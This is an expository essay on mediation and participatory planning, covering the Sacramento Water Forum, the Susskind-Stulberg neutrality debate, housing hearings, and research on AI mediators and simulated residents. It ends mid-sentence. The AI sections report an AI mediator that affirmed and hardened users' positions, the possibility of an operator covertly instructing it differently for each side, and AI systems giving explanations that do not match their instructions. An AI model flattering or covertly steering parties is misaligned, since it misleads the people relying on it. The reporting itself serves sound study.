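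Each side also doubted that the other would keep its word. The environmental groups would lose their leverage once the suppliers had built their pipes and pumps, while some suppliers feared that environmentalists would sign the agreement and then sue under the name of a new group. A single contract covering everything would have taken the lawyers too long, so the parties instead spent nine months attaching the main promises to documents that had legal force, such as suppliers' contracts with the Bureau, the City's water permit and the impact reports for individual projects.

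Five suppliers could not wait for the full agreement and negotiated over their own projects first. All five negotiations nearly broke down over how much environmental damage the supplier's impact report should disclose. The staff warned each supplier that the environmental groups would sue if it published the report unchanged. Each replied that the report was already at the printer, then agreed to one more meeting and settled.

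### What they signed, and how it has fared

By April 2000 all the organisations had signed the agreement. It allowed suppliers to take more river water in average and wet years if they cut back in dry years, saved water and helped to restore fish habitat. In return, the environmental, business and citizens' groups would support the suppliers' projects. A permanent body would monitor progress and reopen talks if conditions changed.

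Sherry and the staff had told members to expect about two years of monthly meetings. The process took six years and cost nearly $10 million, almost all of it from the City and County. The negotiations over river water alone involved hundreds of meetings. The suppliers' staff attended as part of their jobs, but most of the environmental, business and citizens' representatives volunteered their spare time.

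Most of the evidence on results comes from the Forum itself. In the final draft of its renewed agreement, the Water Forum (2025) reports that groundwater has stabilised or risen in many areas and that the Forum has invested over $38.8 million in habitat and public education. Suppliers reduced their demands on the river in the severe drought of 2014–15. Local water use has fallen by 23% since 2013 while the population grew by 15%, though state law also required suppliers to cut use per person. The Forum also reports that the region has built major projects without lawsuits, which is the clearest change from the years before 1993.

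The fish have done less well. According to the Water Forum (2026), salmon and steelhead still face significant threats from poor flows, warm water and ocean conditions. The Forum expects droughts like that of 2014–16, formerly a one-in-a-hundred-year event, to come about once a decade. It opened talks in 2020 on a new agreement that runs to 2050, and members celebrated the signing on 11 May 2026. The utility that Judge Hodge had restricted took part this time, as did all four environmental groups that signed in 2000. Under the 2025 draft, nobody can enforce the agreement in court, so it still depends on members wanting to keep it.

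The Forum's flow rules are also part of a state programme of voluntary agreements with water users. In October 2026, California's regulators voted to include that programme in a new plan for the rivers and delta downstream, according to Newsroom America's *California Adopts First Major Bay-Delta Plan Update Since 1995* (2026), which draws on a governor's office release. The Sacramento agreement has not ended conflict over water in the rest of the state, and CalMatters expects the vote to set up the next fight (*Has the Trump administration doomed Newsom’s water plan?*, 2026).

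### Three conditions for trusting an agreement

*Collaborative Dialogue as a Policy Making Strategy* (Innes and Booher, 2000) opens with the example of the Forum. In *Planning with Complexity* (2010), Judith Innes and the policy consultant David Booher set three conditions under which an agreement deserves trust: the parties must be diverse, depend on one another, and engage in authentic dialogue. Authentic dialogue means that people speak sincerely, accurately and intelligibly, that they really represent those they speak for, and that any subject can be discussed.

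The Forum was diverse, but its representation had gaps. The foothill suppliers joined without the environmental groups from their own counties, after assuring the other participants that they had no serious disagreements with those groups. This was wrong in El Dorado County, where local environmentalists were fighting over growth. When the Sacramento environmentalists learned of the dispute, they stopped negotiating with that county's suppliers. The Forum also worked through existing organisations, so residents who belonged to none had to rely on the City, the County or a neighbourhood association to represent them.

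The members clearly depended on one another, largely because of the courts. Without the Hodge ruling and California's law on environmental impact reports, the suppliers could have gone ahead, and the environmental groups would have had little to offer them. A mediator who used Sherry's methods in a place with weaker environmental law would probably get a different result.

Dialogue was the weakest of the three. The boards' repeated votes showed that representatives spoke for their organisations, and the staff were frank about unwelcome facts. But the talks excluded Auburn Dam, and the staff quickly steered them away from proposals that would hurt the City and County, which were funding the talks. Some members could not follow the hydrologists and trusted them because others did. In 1999 foothill suppliers helped draft a congressional bill for water projects far larger than any the Forum had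 discussed. The environmental groups questioned whether to sign the agreement at all, and the staff had to carry messages between the parties until Congress passed the bill without those projects.

The parties therefore reached a durable agreement even though their dialogue fell short of the standard. This suggests that dependence mattered more than the quality of the dialogue, but one case is not enough to establish this. Connick was also close to the school she was assessing, since she had worked with Innes on how to evaluate such processes in *Outcomes of Collaborative Water Policy Making* (Connick and Innes, 2001).

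### Is Sacramento typical?

Successes attract researchers, so a famous case is little evidence of the usual result. Innes and Booher also point to CALFED, a much larger effort by state and federal agencies and dozens of stakeholder groups to settle conflicts over California's water. It began in 1995 but had problems with money and results, and the state legislature replaced it with a new body in 2009.

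Negotiated rulemaking, in which a US federal agency asks the affected parties to draft a regulation together before it publishes a proposal, offers better comparisons. Supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly using rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. Negotiated rules took about three years on average, nearly as long as ordinary ones. Half of the agency's twelve completed negotiated rules were challenged in court, compared with a quarter to a third of its other significant rules.

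Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations, and that negotiated rules were about a third faster. He also objected to treating all lawsuits alike, since some concerned points the negotiators had never settled and others ended without a judge reviewing the substance. His point about lawsuits is good, because a challenge to one clause does less harm than a challenge to the whole rule. But the agency chose which rules to negotiate, so those rules may have been easier or harder than the rest to begin with. With only twelve rules, neither side could prove much about lawsuits, though the figures do undermine any promise that negotiation reliably keeps disputes out of court.

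*Mediating Land Use Disputes* (2000), by Lawrence Susskind, Mieke van der Wansem and Armand Ciccarelli, is the best-known survey of mediation in planning disputes. It covered about 100 American land-use disputes in which a professional mediator had helped, and included interviews with participants. Around 85% thought well of the process, including most of those whose dispute did not settle. This is encouraging, but participants' satisfaction does not establish that the process was legitimate, and the study had no comparable group of unmediated disputes.

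None of these studies shows whether the environment benefits. *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (2023), by Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and colleagues, examined part of that question by coding 305 published cases from 22 Western democracies. The most consistent predictor of a strong environmental decision was how much power the participants had over it. Intensive discussion went with stronger decisions on nature conservation, but not on environmental health. Including more diverse interests made little difference, which casts some doubt on Innes and Booher's first condition. The study measured how protective the decisions were on paper, so it does not show that rivers or forests recovered.

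### What software could have shortened

Connick's account gives the length of several stages, which makes it possible to ask where an AI system would have saved time.

| Stage | Time taken | Work that software could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study | about a year | briefings, summaries, answers to technical questions | getting opponents to accept the same evidence |
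| Dry-year cuts for each supplier | about a year | testing options, drafting around 20 separate plans | deciding who gives up water |
| Assurances | nine months | checking that linked promises fit together | finding guarantees that both sides believe |
| Correcting the river model | six or seven months | finding and fixing the error | agreeing on assumptions, persuading the Bureau |
| Final votes by the boards | about five months | a summary for each board | meetings, votes, objections from members |

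A current AI system might have found the model error years earlier, which would have spared the parties a second round of negotiation. But the Bureau at first refused to correct the model because that would delay one of its own reports. Forum staff then had to bring together Bureau modellers from separate sections, some of whom did not talk to one another, and get them to agree on how the dams would run in future.

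Moving faster could also have done harm. The staff sometimes prolonged discussions so that representatives would understand what they were committing their organisations to. An AI system could have drafted the trade between wet and dry years in an afternoon. But if it had done so in 1994, for example, the suppliers' boards would probably have voted the trade down, because the suppliers had not yet accepted that their water rights might not guarantee them water in a drought.

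The renewal is a rough check on this. It took about six years, as long as the first agreement, even though the parties had worked together for twenty years and had better models and a tested agreement to build on. Nearly 40 organisations again had to take the text back to their boards. Most of their talks took place before today's AI systems existed, so the renewal does not show how much time those systems would save.

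## Should a mediator correct unequal power? The dispute between Susskind and Stulberg

In Sacramento, Susan Sherry set the voting rules to match the power each group already had. In 1981, Lawrence Susskind and Joseph Stulberg debated in the *Vermont Law Review* whether a mediator may leave unequal power as it is. Susskind headed the planning department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stulberg taught at Baruch College in New York and had mediated labour disputes.

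### Susskind: the mediator answers for the result

Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that the usual test of a labor mediator, whether both sides like their deal and it holds, is too narrow for a dispute over a dam or a power station. A union and an employer are easy to identify, both fear a strike, and they will meet again in a few years. A dispute over a dam has many parties, nobody is sure who should attend, and opponents may have no reason to bargain.

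His argument starts from the people outside the room. An agreement can leave them with pollution or water shortages, and some of them may not have been born yet. Susskind examined three mediated disputes and found this risk in each:

- The Foothills agreement on Denver's water supply might lead to severe shortages, but the city's water users had no chance to choose a representative.
- At Brayton Point in Massachusetts, the parties agreed to convert a power station from oil to coal, which might worsen acid rain across the Northeast.
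- Land-use controls in the Snoqualmie agreement, near Seattle, would push building into other parts of the region.

None of the mediators seemed very worried about this.

Susskind also thought that a signed agreement proves little when the parties are unequal. A strong party can hold out until a weaker one sees that it must accept a small gain or get nothing. Both then sign, and other powerful groups learn that pressure works. He did not expect elected officials or regulators to correct this, because elected officials ignored many of their constituents and all sides distrusted the regulators' calculations.

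He concluded that mediators must see that somebody represents and protects absent people's interests, and that agreements are as fair and stable as possible and set good precedents. A mediator may have to build up a weaker party's ability to negotiate. She should probably refuse to mediate if the parties are so unequal that they are unlikely to find a mutually acceptable deal, and probably withdraw if anyone pushes for a deal that is unjust to another party or to someone absent.

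This assumes that a person who helps to make an agreement shares responsibility for its effects. Susskind wanted affected people to be able to chastise, sue or fire a mediator, which was hardly possible at the time. He proposed attaching mediators to courts or government agencies and asking them to disclose their views on underrepresented groups. Public money would pay for experts to represent groups that could not handle the technical issues. He recognized that a mediator paid only by the richer parties looks biased, and that government grants are awkward because agencies are often parties to the dispute.

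### Stulberg: the duty would cost the mediator the parties' trust

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied with an argument about what makes mediation work:

1. The parties can leave whenever they like and the mediator cannot impose a decision, so she has to rely on persuasion.
2. To persuade them she needs to know what they hide from each other, such as their priorities, the trades they would accept and the splits within their own teams.
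3. They will tell her these things freely only if she has no stake in the outcome and keeps their secrets.
4. A mediator who must secure a fair outcome has a stake in it.

If this is right, Susskind's mediator would hear less and find fewer deals, including ones that help the weaker side. Stulberg gives the example of a team that sticks to a demand only because its members are divided. A mediator who knows this can attack the demand in front of everyone, so the team can drop it without losing face.

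Stulberg's neutral mediator takes an active role. She chooses the meeting place, decides the order of the agenda and challenges each side's assumptions in private meetings. She can also get the parties data or support they lack, but she never tells anyone an offer is unfair.

Stulberg also objected to the duty itself, because a mediator does not know who the absent people are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. To guarantee the best overall result, she would have to forecast how every alternative would affect everyone, and nobody has authorised her to choose for them. Labour deals can harm outsiders too. A wage settlement might hold back public transport and so increase air pollution, yet nobody expects a labour mediator to prevent this. Stulberg thought that if mediation protects the public badly in some disputes, people should settle those disputes in another way.

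Stulberg did consider what a mediator should do about outrageous deals. If a union and an employer agreed on racially discriminatory hiring, he thought the mediator should ask them whether it was legal, whether their members and the authorities would accept it, and whether it served their own interests. If they persisted, she could withdraw as a matter of personal conscience, but her role did not require it.

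### How strong is the objection?

Susskind and Stulberg both want the mediator to be active and would let her withdraw from the discriminatory deal. They differ mainly over whether fairness is part of her job.

The fourth premise treats wanting one side to win and insisting on a minimum standard as the same kind of stake. A mediator who wants the weaker side to win has a reason to misuse what the stronger side tells her. If she has only announced that she will not help with any deal below a stated minimum, she need not care which deal the parties choose above it, so they can still safely tell her most things. Stulberg considered a version of this service and accepted that parties might want it if the mediator explained it at the start. He objected more to calling it mediation than to the service itself, because he thought it was closer to hiring an expert.

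The third premise is a claim about how people behave, and one of Susskind's cases bears on it. The Foothills mediator, Congressman Tim Wirth, had publicly backed one side's position before he began, and the parties still settled. Stulberg suspected that they had guarded what they told Wirth and had cooperated because he could hurt them in Washington. Neither Stulberg nor Susskind had evidence of how freely the parties had spoken to Wirth.

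Neither man changed his position. Three decades later, Stulberg (2012) still defended neutrality, and noted that Susskind avoids the word "neutral" and calls the mediator the "n+1", the person added to the n stakeholders. *Neutrality in 2020* questions whether practising mediators still understand neutrality as Stulberg did. In *Building Consensus*, after more than twenty years of practice, Susskind still listed it as an open question whether fairness requires someone to represent future generations.

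### Planners who negotiate and mediate

City planners often have to negotiate for a city that has its own aims while also mediating between developers and neighbours who differ in money, information and expertise. In *Planning for Possibilities Through Critical Pragmatism*, Forester, Pappalardo and Westin look back at John Forester's research on this from the 1980s. Planners sometimes split the work, with one staff member negotiating and another mediating.

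Forester (1986) published a selection of planners' own descriptions of the work. One put technical skill at a quarter of the job and diplomacy at the rest. Developers knew the zoning rules and spoke with one voice, the planners said, while one group of neighbours might come about traffic one week and another about shadows the next. They described several ways of handling this:

- **Early warning.** A planner told each side the other's objections before the public hearing, so that nobody first heard them in an angry meeting. One planner called this "pre-mediating".
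- **Information.** Planners explained the rules and precedents to neighbours but tried not to sway them, because the neighbours would have to live with the building.
- **Coaching.** They told developers what the neighbourhood and the local board cared about, and urged them to meet the neighbours.
- **Timing.** Delay costs developers money, and a planner could answer them in two days or two months. One waited until a developer was fully committed before asking for changes, because the developer might have walked away if asked earlier.

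A planner can do all this without any power to decide, and some of it clearly helps the weaker side. But in these accounts planners mostly coached developers, whom they found easier to deal with. One planner described a mayor who might kick him under the table to stop him from raising problems too early. The accounts also come from the planners themselves, so they do not show whether neighbours ended up with better terms.

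Other facilitators are reluctant to steer. Westin (2019), in *Rethinking power in participatory planning*, recalls that he and his fellow facilitators in Sweden used to say "We should not control the process". He came to think that power over others can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that facilitators need to be able to tell the difference. By that standard, a planner who slows down an application should be able to justify the delay.

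### A developer, a tenants' group and people who have not moved in

Suppose a developer wants to replace a block of 80 rented flats with a new block of 200. The tenants' group, unlike the developer, has no lawyers. If the talks fail, each household will have to leave with £5,000, the legal minimum. Delay is expensive for the developer, which would pay up to £20,000 per household to avoid it. The future residents of the new block do not know that the talks concern them.

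| Step | Susskind's mediator | Stulberg's mediator | Forester's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the case | refuses if the tenants are too weak to bargain | accepts if both sides want to talk | has it already, because the developer needs a permit |
| Preparation | finds money for a tenants' lawyer and someone to speak for future residents | explains the process and helps either side get data | tells the tenants about the plans early and explains the rules |
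| Private talks | checks that the tenants understand their options | tests how much power each side thinks it has | passes on each side's concerns and times requests for changes |
| Tenants are about to accept £7,000 | questions whether this is fair, and may withdraw | asks whether it meets their needs, then respects their answer | may suggest permit conditions to the board |
| The deal makes the new flats worse | objects for the future residents | asks whether anyone could block the deal | checks the plans against the rules |

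The £7,000 offer is the hardest point for Stulberg. If the developer has told the mediator in caucus that it would pay £20,000, she cannot hint at this to the tenants. But a tenants' lawyer could estimate the cost of delay from the planning file and advise them to hold out. The lawyer would do more for the tenants than a sympathetic mediator could, and the developer could keep confiding in the mediator. Stulberg already lets mediators help parties find resources, so his objection largely doesn't apply to this part of Susskind's programme. Sherry's negotiation training in Sacramento probably helped the least experienced participants most.

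Susskind's position is harder to apply to the future residents. Suppose the lawyer gets each household £20,000. This costs the developer £1.04 million more than the £7,000 offer, and the developer recovers the money by leaving out a lift and a play area. The developer and the tenants are both content, but the future residents have to live without these facilities. Susskind wants the mediator to strengthen the weaker party and to protect the absent one, but his criteria do not cover what she should do when these duties conflict.

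Stulberg's mediator would leave the decision about the lift to the council's building standards. That is sensible if the council has good standards and, unlike Aalborg's council, can get its decisions enforced.

### What changes when the mediator is an AI system

An AI mediator could talk privately with all 80 households and the developer on the same evening, much as the Habermas Machine collects each participant's opinion separately. A tenant who never speaks at meetings could explain that she needs a ground-floor flat more than the money.

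Whether a tenant should confide in the system depends on who runs it. The operator writes the system's instructions and may be able to read the conversations. If the developer is paying, tenants have good reason to hold back, even if the system treats everyone alike. Splitting the bill equally, which Susskind thought best for human mediators, would be hard on the tenants. The city could pay instead, though it may want the new flats built.

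The parties also cannot cross-examine an AI mediator as they could a person. A human mediator has a reputation to lose, and the parties can press her on why she spent so long with the developer. An AI system can give a fluent explanation that does not match the instructions it is following. But an outside tester could run the same dispute through the system a hundred times, swapping the parties' names to see whether the proposals change, which nobody can do with a human mediator. The tester would need the exact model and instructions, and the tenants would need someone to sue if the test showed bias.

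### An experiment with AI preparation

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI system for pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before the parties meet. Human mediators often skip this. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

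The system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in four roles: estimating the participant's preferences and mood, holding the conversation, checking each message before the participant saw it, and writing a report for a human mediator. Its instructions were to ask questions and not to offer solutions. It was also not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to admit this if asked.

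Each university student played one of three flatmates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. The other two flatmates were fictional, and the AI system had no information about what they wanted. In the first study, 20 students prepared with the system and 18 with a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. They rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after.

The AI system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95. But it affirmed students' statements about twice as often as the mediators did. Students who used the AI system came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to rate them as less important. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI system was hardening people's positions.

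They then wrote a "neutral" version with instructions to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. The checking part became stricter and intervened in 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. Another 22 students used this version.

| Average before → after | Human mediator | Affirming AI | Neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 3.09 → 3.73* | 2.80 → 3.47* | 3.00 → 3.41 |
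| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.18 → 3.91* | 3.27 → 4.07* | 3.68 → 4.09 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 2.91 → 3.82* | 3.53 → 3.87 | 3.68 → 4.41* |
| Feeling ready to stay true to one's principles | 4.09 → 4.27 | 3.60 → 4.07* | 3.77 → 4.09 |
| Share of messages that affirmed the student | 18.9% | 36.6% | 16.8% |
| Change in how important the issues seemed | −0.36 | +0.20 | no figure |

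An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise. The neutral version affirmed students about as rarely as the human mediators did, but the rise in trust was no longer significant. With groups this small, that may be due to chance. The second study has no figure for issue importance, so it is also unclear whether the new instructions stopped positions from hardening. No negotiation followed in either study, so the results cover how prepared people felt but not what they could obtain.

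A few lines of instructions changed how the system treated people, which is the most useful finding for the dispute between Susskind and Stulberg. The affirming version behaved more like a supporter, and the neutral one more like Stulberg's mediator, who challenges everyone. An operator could give the developer one version and the tenants the other, and neither side could tell from its own conversation. It is also not obvious which version the tenants should want. Firmer positions could prevent flatmates from reaching a deal, but tenants who are about to accept £7,000 may need some firmness.

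### When one side has the better AI

Researchers can use simulations to test such imbalances before real tenants face them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a simulation from 330 Chinese civil disputes and ran more than 14,000 mediations in it. LLMs played both the mediator and the parties, and the researchers could make a party competitive or accommodating, for example. Legal experts compared simulated mediations with human ones in 20 disputes and usually saw little difference. They preferred the human mediator's awareness of fairness in 25% of cases and the simulated mediator's in 10%, and called the rest a tie.

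The simulation counts a mediation as successful if every party accepts the result. It also scores satisfaction, consensus, the risk of a lawsuit and the mediator's grasp of the issues and the law. These measures fit Stulberg's idea of success better than Susskind's, because none of them covers what happens to people outside the talks. If an accommodating tenant accepted £7,000, that acceptance would count towards a success.

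Parties may also bring their own AI agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had LLMs bargain with one another as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got much better deals than others for the people they represented, and some made expensive mistakes such as overspending. The tenants might still be better off with a free chatbot than with no adviser, but the developer could afford a stronger model and lawyers to check its work.

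An AI mediator might also favour whichever side writes more. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of that list. Two of the three models tested as judges rated the padded answer better more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, and they were judging answers rather than mediating, but a city could test a mediator the same way by padding the developer's submission.

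Giving both sides the same AI agent would reduce differences in negotiating skill, but the developer could still wait longer than the tenants. Bargaining theory predicts that even equally skilled negotiators will split the gains according to what each would get without a deal. Raising the £5,000 legal minimum might therefore help the tenants more than a better AI agent would.

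## Housing hearings in Massachusetts: who is missing, and whether simulated residents can fill the gap

In the last example, nobody objected on behalf of the future residents when the developer left out the lift. Many planning systems rely on public hearings to reach people left out of private talks, because anyone may come and speak. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) examines who speaks at them in 97 cities and towns around Boston.

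### Who speaks

Massachusetts law requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns in the area record each speaker's name and address. The researchers collected planning and zoning board minutes from 2015 to 2017, selected the hearings on projects with more than one home, and coded each comment as for, against or neutral. Using software that tolerates misspellings, they found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file. The file shows when each person registered at their current address, which is a rough guide to how long they have lived there.

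| | Speakers | Other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

The voter file does not show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property deeds in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town's population but 22% of its 85 speakers.

Opponents of new housing made 63% of the comments, and supporters made 14.6%. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these towns chose to keep a state law that lets some affordable housing projects bypass local zoning. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported new housing. The comparison is inexact, because a person can favour affordable housing in general and still object to a new building next door.

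The boards listened to objections, and a hearing can shrink a project without anyone voting it down. In Cambridge, a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After neighbours complained, board members asked for studies of the parking and the ground, and three months later the developer came back with three homes and twice as many parking spaces for each. In Worcester, a developer cut a scheme from 36 flats to 24 and then withdrew it. These two cases don't show how often this happens. Some neighbours also brought lawyers, and the researchers traced a few speakers to lawsuits over the same projects.

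Speakers are unrepresentative outside Massachusetts too. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, matched over 100,000 speakers at council meetings in 115 California cities to voter records. The speakers were older, whiter, more often male and more often homeowners than registered voters overall. Opposition to building may vary more from place to place than this demographic skew does, since comments on land use in California leaned slightly in favour of development. That support is probably inflated, because the researchers could not separate developers from other members of the public.

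### Whether online meetings change who speaks

Speakers at hearings in the same Massachusetts towns were still unrepresentative of voters when the pandemic moved the hearings online, even though online meetings should be easier to attend for anyone kept away by travel or childcare. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) matched 798 people who spoke between March and September 2020 to voter records. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters, and the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher. Only 13% of comments supported new housing and 61% opposed it, almost the same as in person. This is an imperfect test of online meetings, because the pandemic hit renters and young families hard and may have kept them from taking part.

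California allows a cleaner comparison because 61 cities there stopped taking live remote comments at different times, often for accidental reasons such as an expired software contract. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that had stopped with cities that had not yet stopped. Fewer people spoke once remote access ended, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. The effort of attending therefore seems to affect the number of speakers more than the mix.

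### Why future residents are absent

People who would live in the new homes have even less reason to attend than local renters. Suppose 3,000 households in the region might apply for the 36 flats in Worcester. Each would have about a one in eighty chance of getting a flat, so few would give up an evening to support the scheme, whereas a neighbour who expects more traffic is certain to be affected. Most of those attending could therefore be neighbours, even if the 36 households stood to gain more than the neighbours would lose.

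Many possible residents also live in another town, where they won't hear about the project and can't vote for the officials who decide on it. In many Massachusetts towns, even tenants next door may not hear about it, because the notice goes to their landlord. Nobody can invite the actual future residents, since nobody knows who they are until the apartments are rented or sold.

Choosing speakers who match the town's population would not solve this. In the first Massachusetts study, older speakers and men were no more likely than other speakers to oppose housing. The researchers attribute the opposition mainly to who has a reason to attend. Even a perfect sample of the town would include only people who already live there.

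The public may not want equal voices either. de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Learning about the imbalance made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter. A council that gave future residents a voice might therefore have to defend that decision to its voters.

### A thousand simulated residents

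LLM agents, which are programs that use an LLM to play a role or carry out a task, could speak for absent people at almost no cost. An early design came from Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, who tried it on two districts of Beijing. It works in six steps:

1. The researchers divide a district into blocks, keep the existing housing, and leave 42 blocks to plan. Each can become a school, hospital, clinic, park or open space, or an area for business, offices or recreation.
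2. They create 1,000 resident agents whose age, sex, education and family size follow the census. They add some people with special needs, such as old people living alone. An LLM writes each agent a short description, and each gets an address in the existing housing.
3. Each agent names the three to five land uses it most needs.
4. A planner agent looks at the map and drafts a plan.
5. The agents in one neighbourhood discuss the draft in a "fishbowl". In each of three rounds, 50 of them speak and the rest receive a summary.
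6. The planner agent revises that neighbourhood's plan and moves on to the next.

The researchers scored each plan by how many of the agents' needs it met within 500 metres of their homes. An agent that asked for a school, a clinic and a park, but had only the school and clinic within that distance, would count as two-thirds satisfied. In one district the average was 0.787, about 11% above the best of the alternatives, which included plans by professional planners.

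This is a weak test, because an LLM generated the needs and the alternative plans took no account of them. The score shows that the plan suited simulated Beijing residents, but no real resident judged it. The design also could not have helped in Worcester, because all the agents live in existing homes and the plan adds no housing. Nobody represents newcomers, and the conflict over new homes never arises.

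Later systems have similar problems. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also scores plans partly by the satisfaction of stakeholders played by an LLM. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) had LLMs vote on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers. The agents' votes showed a stronger aversion to taxes than a standard transport model implied. The study compared the votes with that model but not with a real vote, so it is unclear whether the agents or the model came closer to what residents want.

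### Reporting disagreement

Unlike the Beijing system, which always ends with one plan, KITA AI can end by reporting that the parties still disagree. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues designed it around needs that UN stakeholders had described (*KITA AI*, 2026). It has three main parts. The Agent Builder lists the people a policy would affect and gives each an agent with a demographic identity and an ethical outlook. The Debate Engine makes the agents state their proposals and reasons in a fixed form. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. The engine works out which proposals survive from the resulting map of arguments. The Report Engine then sets out each position and assesses it by several standards, such as the UN's development goals.

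For the Worcester flats, such a report might state that neighbours and newcomers agree on trees and parking but not on the number of homes, and give each side's reasons. A zoning board would find that more useful than a vague compromise, and agonists would prefer it too. But the report depends on the first step, because if the Agent Builder leaves out newcomers, no later step will add them.

Whether simulated parties agree also depends heavily on the procedure. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a moderator showed three simulated stakeholders a proposed compromise, and no debate ended in full agreement because each agent wanted a different change. Full agreement rose to 95% of debates when the moderator combined the changes into one text and let the agents answer only yes or no. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changed only the instructions of the agent that summarised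 the discussion, so that it also suggested compromises. Agents that had struggled to agree then reached agreement reliably.

A board should therefore not treat agreement or deadlock among simulated residents as a forecast of what real people would do. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues themselves warn against treating KITA AI's results as a consultation with the population.

### How well a profile predicts a person

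Most of these simulated residents are built from a profile, such as "renter, 34, two children". Profiles predict opinions poorly even when no LLM is involved. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Hu and Collier in which facts such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks.

These facts tend to explain much more of the variation in LLMs' answers than in real people's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

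Simulated groups therefore differ too much from one another and too little within themselves. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern across three model families and three surveys. Party loyalty explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real people's answers. The lost variety could matter a lot in a housing dispute. Einstein and colleagues cite evidence that some renters in expensive cities expect new buildings to raise their rents. If an LLM portrays renters as wanting more housing, its simulated renters may never mention this concern.

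The exaggerated differences can also point the wrong way. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) made 110 comparisons between demographic groups in a human survey to see which group favoured a position more. The simulated citizens got the direction right in 49 cases and wrong in 51, with ten ties, so a planner using them to find out whether young or old residents were keener on a scheme would do no better than guessing.

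Adding a real person's answers makes simulations more accurate. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), some agents received only seven demographic facts, while others received about 175 answers from a real person. The second group's answers about retirement were on average 29% closer to the human results. The demographic agents also answered nearly all the factual questions about finance correctly, and so failed to reproduce people's mistakes and "don't know" answers. A simulated resident based only on demographics might likewise answer questions about the zoning code far better than the person it represents.

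### Agents that speak for one real person

Another approach starts with an interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the main results of a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each. An LLM agent then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the scores allow for people's own inconsistency by dividing the share of a person's answers the agent matches by the share the person repeats two weeks later. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 66%, the agent scores about 0.83. Agents built from interviews averaged 0.83, while agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

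That is a modest gain from two hours of talk, and it may not be dependable. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites a later study in which agents with full personal profiles were no more accurate than those with demographic facts alone. But basing an agent on a real person has another advantage, since that person can read what the agent wrote and correct it.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website built on this idea. A user's agent interviews her and stores what it learns in a text file, its "memory". It looks through the open discussions at intervals she sets, joins those for which it judges it has enough information about her views, and writes an opinion for her. It may also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method, an aggregation rule, then compares the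 statements in pairs and picks a winner. The user can edit her agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her something her agent did that may have misrepresented her.

Low and colleagues found that few people used these controls. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. Changes to the memory affect only future discussions, so users have to find and correct old mistakes one by one.

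The agents also sounded alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745 for similarity, against 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, but it suggests that an agent should ask its user about a housing scheme before giving an opinion on it, even if it already knows a lot about her.

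Researchers mostly from Google DeepMind tested how people feel about being represented in this way. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three procedures, with a different topic for each:

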